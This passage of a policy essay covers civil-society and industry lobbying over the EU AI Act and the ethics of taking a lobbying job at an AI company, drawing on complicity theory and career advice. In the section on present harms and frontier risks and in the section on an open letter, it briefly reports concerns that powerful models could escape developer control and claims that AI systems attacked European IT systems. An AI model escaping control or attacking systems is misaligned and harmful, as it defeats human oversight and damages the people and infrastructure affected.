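Civil society did worse in the fight over who decides whether a system is high-risk. Under the 2021 proposal, every system in a listed area such as hiring automatically counted as high-risk. Parliament's position allowed a company to opt out by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant harm. During the trilogue, the Commission instead proposed a filter with three conditions for exempting a system from the high-risk rules, and companies would judge for themselves whether their systems met them.

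Over a hundred organisations called this a "dangerous loophole", because a company would decide whether the law applied to it. They wanted the automatic rule back. Parliament's own legal service wrote that the compromise left "wide room to producers" and seemed to contradict the general aim of the Act. Outside groups seldom get that kind of official support, but it made little difference. The negotiators adjusted the text and agreed on the filter in principle in late October 2023. By the day of the December talks, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* already listed self-assessment as a victory for the companies.

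The adopted Act has some safeguards. A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and a company that exempts its system from that category must write down its reasons and register the system. But the Act dropped Parliament's proposal that companies notify the authorities. Instead, authorities can ask to see the reasons, which is close to what Microsoft had proposed.

The groups faced more opponents here than on the impact assessment. Uber, Snap, Spotify and many European companies had complained about the high-risk categories. Returning to the automatic rule would also have brought trivial uses back under the high-risk duties. A narrower filter that an authority had to approve might have found more support, though the companies would have resisted that too.

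The argument returned when the Digital Omnibus proposed ending that registration. Before the 2026 trilogue, Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that the changes went far beyond the "technical" ones the Commission had announced, and that the Commission had skipped basic democratic procedure. Agence Europe's *Thirty European organisations call for Annex I of AI Act* reports that about thirty digital-rights organisations wrote on 8 April to protect another part of the law, the annex on AI in regulated products.

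The result was mixed. Von Eynern and Schnock report in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* that Parliament and Council restored the registration duty but kept the delay to the high-risk rules. Academics and data protection authorities had also criticised the Omnibus, so the groups can claim only part of the credit. They had also spent months defending a safeguard they had thought too weak in 2023.

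### Present harms and frontier risks

Civil society organisations disagree about what the law is mainly for. EDRi, Access Now and Corporate Europe Observatory concentrate on harms AI already causes. Corporate Europe Observatory cites algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia that led to false accusations of benefit fraud. The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute and CeSIA focus more on the most powerful models, which could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack or escape their developers' control.

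Corporate Europe Observatory argues that attention to existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, helped the AI companies. In its view, the subject gave executives access to senior politicians, let them make voluntary promises about a distant future, and drew attention away from discrimination and surveillance.

The final Code of Practice gives this some support, since it lists loss of control among the risks to assess but leaves out discrimination. But concern about extreme risks also helped produce the Act's tier for the most advanced models. Google opposed that tier, which it would have had little reason to do if such concerns had simply served the companies. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of this summer also showed that the future in question is less distant than it looked in 2023.

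The division is not complete. Corporate Europe Observatory's own study quotes a Future Society report that calls companies irresponsible for warning of great dangers and then racing to build more dangerous models. Safety organisations still seem more willing to work with company staff. For example, CeSIA and The Future Society helped to organise an international appeal for "red lines" on AI, whose signatories included an OpenAI co-founder and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

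### Who pays

Foundations and wealthy donors pay for much of this work. EDRi has relied heavily on foundations, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The Future of Life Institute is much richer, mainly because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper in 2021.

Some of the funding for AI safety groups comes from people with a stake in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute still lobbies for strict enforcement against AI companies, including Anthropic, so the connection has not obviously softened its position. Funders probably have more influence over which subjects an organisation can afford to work on than over the positions it takes. A digital-rights group that loses a grant for AI may have to drop the subject, even if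 its staff think it is important.

Registering as non-commercial does not prove that an organisation is independent. LobbyControl describes the Center for Data Innovation, which urged the Trump administration to "fight back against EU laws", as a think tank funded by large technology companies. The Transparency Register lists the main funders of non-commercial organisations, so candidates can check who funds an organisation before applying.

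### The letter and the forum

In November 2026, the AI safety groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter urging EU leaders to have the Act fully enforced. Two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the newest models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. They also asked the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada had proposed.

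A month before the November letter, 59 leaders from science, technology and business had sent the same heads of government a competing one, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). The first of its five priorities was "Simplification over Suffocation". The Commission had been sending OpenAI and Anthropic questions since August, so the November letter did not start the enforcement, but it may make it a little harder for governments to ask the Commission to be lenient.

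The Advisory Forum gives civil society a more regular role. Its new non-commercial co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, has equal standing with the industry co-chair, which is very different from 9 places out of 138. The Forum can only advise, though. The centre's American parent organisation has also long accepted donations from technology companies, so some digital-rights groups may have preferred another candidate. At the meeting on 16 November, members heard from the AI Office about its enforcement work and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. Lázaro Cabrera's two-year term covers the start of most high-risk rules.

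## The case for working inside and the charge of complicity

Companies get far more meetings with EU officials than civil society does, so a candidate who wants a stronger AI Act might reasonably look for a job at a company. They could try to improve the company's position from within, then use its access to promote it. The objection is that they would also have to promote positions that weaken the law, and would share responsibility for them.

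### What the company job offers

Company staff can find out things about the models that outsiders have to guess. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that employees who design safety policies have access to the people and systems those policies are for. In Brussels, an employee could ask the engineers how long a proposed test takes before telling the Commission that it is impractical. But technical knowledge also makes it easier to find respectable reasons against a duty the company dislikes, and officials often can't check them. Much of what an employee learns is also confidential, so the company decides which of those facts officials hear.

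A policy officer may also see a position while it is still a draft. Corporate Europe Observatory could criticise Meta's table of rewordings only after Meta had sent it to governments, but someone on Meta's team could have argued for removing a line beforehand. Outsiders would seldom hear of such successes, so it is hard to tell how often they happen and easy for employees to overestimate their influence. An employee who loses the argument still has to defend the line in meetings.

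Officials meet a company's lobbyists to hear the company's position, and a lobbyist who used the meetings to argue for something else would not keep the job for long. A lobbyist who does the job well also lends credibility to the company's bad requests. An official who trusts a lobbyist on how to evaluate models will probably also listen when that lobbyist explains why the company should not have to publish the results.

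The last benefit is to the employee's later career. 80,000 Hours thinks that, for many people, the skills, contacts and reputation gained at these companies are among the best they can get for a career in AI safety. The advantage is probably smaller in policy than in engineering, because NGOs also teach people to draft amendments and deal with officials, but few can teach them to train a large model.

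### The career advice and its critics

80,000 Hours substantially updated its guide in August 2024, drawing on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It recommends some governance research and advocacy roles at AI companies, alongside technical safety and security work. It says governance staff often do useful work, such as contributing to the US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because the companies are shaping the rules for themselves and their competitors.

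The guide advises against communications jobs, along with sales, marketing and most other business roles, unless the candidate trusts the leadership enough "to feel awesome about them being a force for good". Its reason is that these jobs mainly make the company more successful, which speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

A Brussels post can fall on either side of this line. OpenAI's safety policy lead would have done something close to the advocacy that 80,000 Hours recommends, while Microsoft's government affairs manager does something close to communications. Anthropic's post is harder to place because it includes sales support. The 80,000 Hours guide is mainly about catastrophic risk, so it is less useful to someone who cares most about discrimination or copyright. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

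Some critics find this advice too lenient. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* complains that the 80,000 Hours job board has listed posts at AI companies that "look like policy lobbying roles". Others in AI safety advise against taking any job at a company building the most powerful models. They argue that commercial pressure gradually changes what employees work on and believe, and that nobody who joins now will have enough influence to slow the company down. They also think the same people could do more good in public policy, because many policymakers are privately worried and a crisis could change the law quickly. Their opponents reply that this assumes the companies will fail at safety whatever their staff do, and that if success is reasonably likely, even a tiny improvement in the odds would justify devoting a career to it.

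Most of this debate is about researchers, and only some of it applies to lobbyists. *Ten people on the inside* argues that ten thoughtful safety staff could substantially reduce the risk from an AI company that gives them very little. A researcher there can run a useful experiment even if the leadership doesn't care about it, but a lobbyist can't send the Commission a useful paper that the leadership dislikes. The argument for working on public policy does apply directly, since someone who could do OpenAI's Brussels job could probably do a similar one at the Future of Life Institute.

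The philosopher Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. He explains the decision in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He gives a double-digit probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks he could rightly work there even if it did more harm than good, provided his own work was good.

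Carlsmith's reasons for working at Anthropic support a lobbying job less well than his own work on Claude's character. He writes that he doesn't know the details of the company's policy advocacy and might push harder for regulation than it does. He also says he won't feel obliged to defend its conduct. He can work on Claude's character despite that disagreement, but for a Brussels lobbyist it could come up in every meeting. One reader replied that the post read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty.

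### Would someone else write the paper?

Suppose a policy officer at an AI company thinks providers should have to assess their models for large-scale discrimination. A manager asks for a paper arguing, as Google and Microsoft did over the Code of Practice, that the assessment should be optional. The officer could reason that a colleague would write it anyway. This is the argument from replaceability, which people also use to justify taking the job.

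80,000 Hours rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. Companies try to hire the best applicant, so the person who gets the offer will probably do harmful work better than the runner-up would have. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, in which case each new employee adds to the total amount of work. And if someone believes the work is harmful, common-sense morality gives them a strong reason not to do it, even if someone else would.

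The shortage may be less severe in lobbying than in engineering. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, so experienced people are available. But OpenAI presumably hired these executives because it expected them to be more persuasive than the next-best candidates, which supports the guide's first point.

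Replaceability counts for more if the runner-up would do greater harm. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a rival who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If actions are judged by their results, as utilitarianism holds, George should obviously accept. Williams thinks this overlooks each person's special responsibility for their own actions. The course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) call the view Williams rejects "negative responsibility", because it holds people responsible for what others do.

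On this view, the officer cannot justify writing the paper just because a keener colleague would otherwise write it. The comparison with George is imperfect, because George slows the weapons research simply by being less keen, while an officer who deliberately wrote a weak paper would be deceiving the employer. George also has a family to support and no other offer, so a candidate who could work at The Future Society has less excuse than he does. But making an assessment optional is much less serious than making chemical weapons.

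### Complicity in a lobbying paper

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) criticises a theory by the philosopher Christopher Kutz. Kutz holds that people are accountable for a wrong their group commits if they intentionally take part in it, even if they make no difference to the result. One of his examples is Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who does research, funded by the Defense Department, on technology that the military will probably use in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

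An officer who said "I only write the papers" would be in the same position. The paper makes sense only as an attempt to weaken the Code, so on Kutz's theory the officer is accountable for that attempt together with everyone else who worked on it. This holds even if the officer privately disagreed with the paper or someone else would have written it instead.

Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because some people can hold a flattering view of their work without any discomfort. She asks instead whether that view is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. A lobbyist who claims to be a safety advocate inside a company would have to show that the job leaves room for safety advocacy. If the company judges the lobbyist's performance each year by how many duties the company avoided, the claim looks doubtful, even if it is sincere.

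Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. In a summary of their own book, Goodin and Lepora define it as a contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, and each bears full responsibility. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for the blame that a contributor deserves:

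blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. Contribution depends on how essential the act was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the person made the plan or followed it. The officer who disagrees with the discrimination paper doesn't share its purpose, so the second part of the formula is zero. The first part isn't, because the officer wrote the paper voluntarily and knew what it was for. A colleague who only checked the references contributed less. The director who planned the campaign may be one of the people committing the wrong.

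Replaceability matters more to Lepora and Goodin than to Kutz, because an act that others would have done anyway is less essential. Nobody can measure the terms of their formula, and the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* calls the framework "a bit clunky". But the framework is useful because it makes people notice early that they have something to justify. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". An officer could write the discrimination paper to keep enough influence to protect the rules on dangerous models. On their view this might be the right choice, but the officer should still admit contributing to a wrong.

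All of this applies only if the request is wrong. OpenAI's request about job descriptions wasn't wrong, and thoughtful people can disagree about the right computing threshold. An employee who would have chosen a different threshold isn't complicit in a wrong just for defending the company's number.

### When an objection inside has force

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight if the person could credibly leave and their departure would hurt the organisation. But if leaving is easy, the people most likely to complain may go first. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that exit and voice are separate decisions, since people can also stay and keep quiet, or complain on their way out.

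80,000 Hours recounts two episodes at OpenAI. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in autumn 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Altman regained control. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff did leave, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved their team. The first group had advantages besides its numbers, since Altman also wanted to return and Microsoft appeared ready to hire the staff.

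A Brussels lobbyist who objects alone is closer to the second group. They are most likely to succeed if they object before the leadership has approved a position, especially if they can also give a commercial reason, such as the embarrassment a leak of the paper would cause. Seniority also helps, because in the middle of a trilogue a company can't replace someone the negotiators trust as easily as it can replace a new analyst. But even a senior person will probably lose when the request they object to would save the company a lot of money. Carlsmith is similarly wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing good at great cost to its business.

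### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. One possible provision would improve the AI Act by 100 units, and another would damage it by 100. A candidate working for a company would raise the chance of the helpful provision by 3 percentage points, but would also have to defend bad requests, which would raise the chance of the harmful provision by 1 point. At an NGO, the candidate would raise the chance of the helpful provision by 1.5 points and have no effect on the harmful one.

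| Post | Better provision | Harmful provision | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3% of 100 = 3 | 1% of 100 = 1 | 2 |
| NGO | 1.5% of 100 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Company, with twice the harmful effect | 3% of 100 = 3 | 2% of 100 = 2 | 1 |

The company post is better in the first case and worse in the last, and the two posts are equal if the harmful effect is 1.5 points. Nobody can estimate their influence on a law to within half a percentage point, so the candidate can't rely on a sum like this to decide. It does show that the candidate should think about the harmful effect as carefully as the good one, which is difficult because people who take a job to improve the law will naturally spend more time imagining how they might succeed.

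The sum leaves out who would otherwise get the job. Suppose the company's runner-up would add 1 point to the chance of the better provision and 2 points to the chance of the harmful one, a net loss of 1 unit. Taking the job would then improve matters by 3 units instead of 2. This is the argument about George's keener rival, put in numbers. But the NGO also has a runner-up, and if that person is as good as the candidate, the candidate would add nothing by working there.

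Other considerations missing from the sum favour the NGO. Good lobbying may make the whole company more successful, including at building dangerous models. The sum also simply subtracts the harm that the candidate helps to cause from the benefits, which Williams and Kutz would probably not accept. But NGOs sometimes promote bad provisions by mistake, so the zero in the table is generous to the NGO.

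### Shares, contracts and changing one's mind

An employee who holds shares in an AI company gains by defeating a costly legal duty. Carlsmith intends to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he admits that some risk of bias remains. A commenter on his post asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, since his own work might show that training or releasing a model was unsafe. 80,000 Hours says that high pay and rewards for staying lead some people to leave later than they think they should.

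People who leave may not be free to explain why. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreements. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but has dropped them and does not enforce the old ones. A candidate should ask about the leaving terms before signing anything.

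Carlsmith also agreed on terms for his writing before he joined Anthropic. He needs approval to publish anything about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. The same terms would help a lobbyist much less, because an article about the AI Act would be about the lobbyist's work and so would need approval.

Employees' views can also drift towards those of the people around them. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs for that reason, and it advises employees to keep friends outside the company. Carlsmith had published many of his main views before joining, so he and others can see whether they change. He won't promise to resist every change, since his new colleagues may sometimes be right. A lobbyist could similarly write down in advance which requests would be unacceptable and give the list to a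 friend. This could help NGO staff too, because they also work among people who mostly agree with them.

### Moving between sides, and working for the regulator

Officials who leave an EU institution must report any job they plan to take within two years, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials generally may not lobby their former institution for a year on matters they handled in their last three years there. Former commissioners may not lobby the Commission on their old portfolios for two years, and former MEPs may not lobby Parliament for six months. The EU has no equivalent waiting period for people who move between companies and NGOs, though confidentiality clauses in their contracts may still apply.

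A candidate could also work for a public authority. 80,000 Hours recommends government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, while noting that they can't match company pay. In the EU, the closest equivalent is the AI Office, which has enforcement powers that no NGO has. Starting at a company could make it harder to move to a public authority later, because governments may worry about the independence of applicants, especially those who still hold shares in the company.

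Officials face the problem of complicity too. Someone at the Commission had to draft the Omnibus proposal to end the registration of exempted systems. If that person disagreed with it, they were in much the same position as the officer with the discrimination paper, but with lower pay and probably a clearer duty to serve the public.

### Conditions for taking the job

80,000 Hours is most favourable to jobs that directly target catastrophic risk, at companies that acknowledge the risk. It wants candidates to understand the dangers well, think for themselves and be financially and psychologically ready to quit. It also tells them to judge a company's intentions by costly actions, such as large investments, rather than rely on its statements. For a Brussels post, the company's recent submissions on the AI Act would be good evidence, and a candidate could ask to read them before accepting.

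Carlsmith's conditions are mostly about when to leave. He would see being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to go, and he hopes to admit the mistake and leave if he concludes that he should not have joined. A lobbyist who took Kutz's theory seriously would also need the freedom to decline particular papers. Few companies would put that in a contract, but a manager's reaction to a request for it would be informative.

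The people who advise against all such jobs require that the company be able to notice when its safety work is failing, and then hold back from more powerful models until it understands them better. In their view, no major AI company meets this condition.
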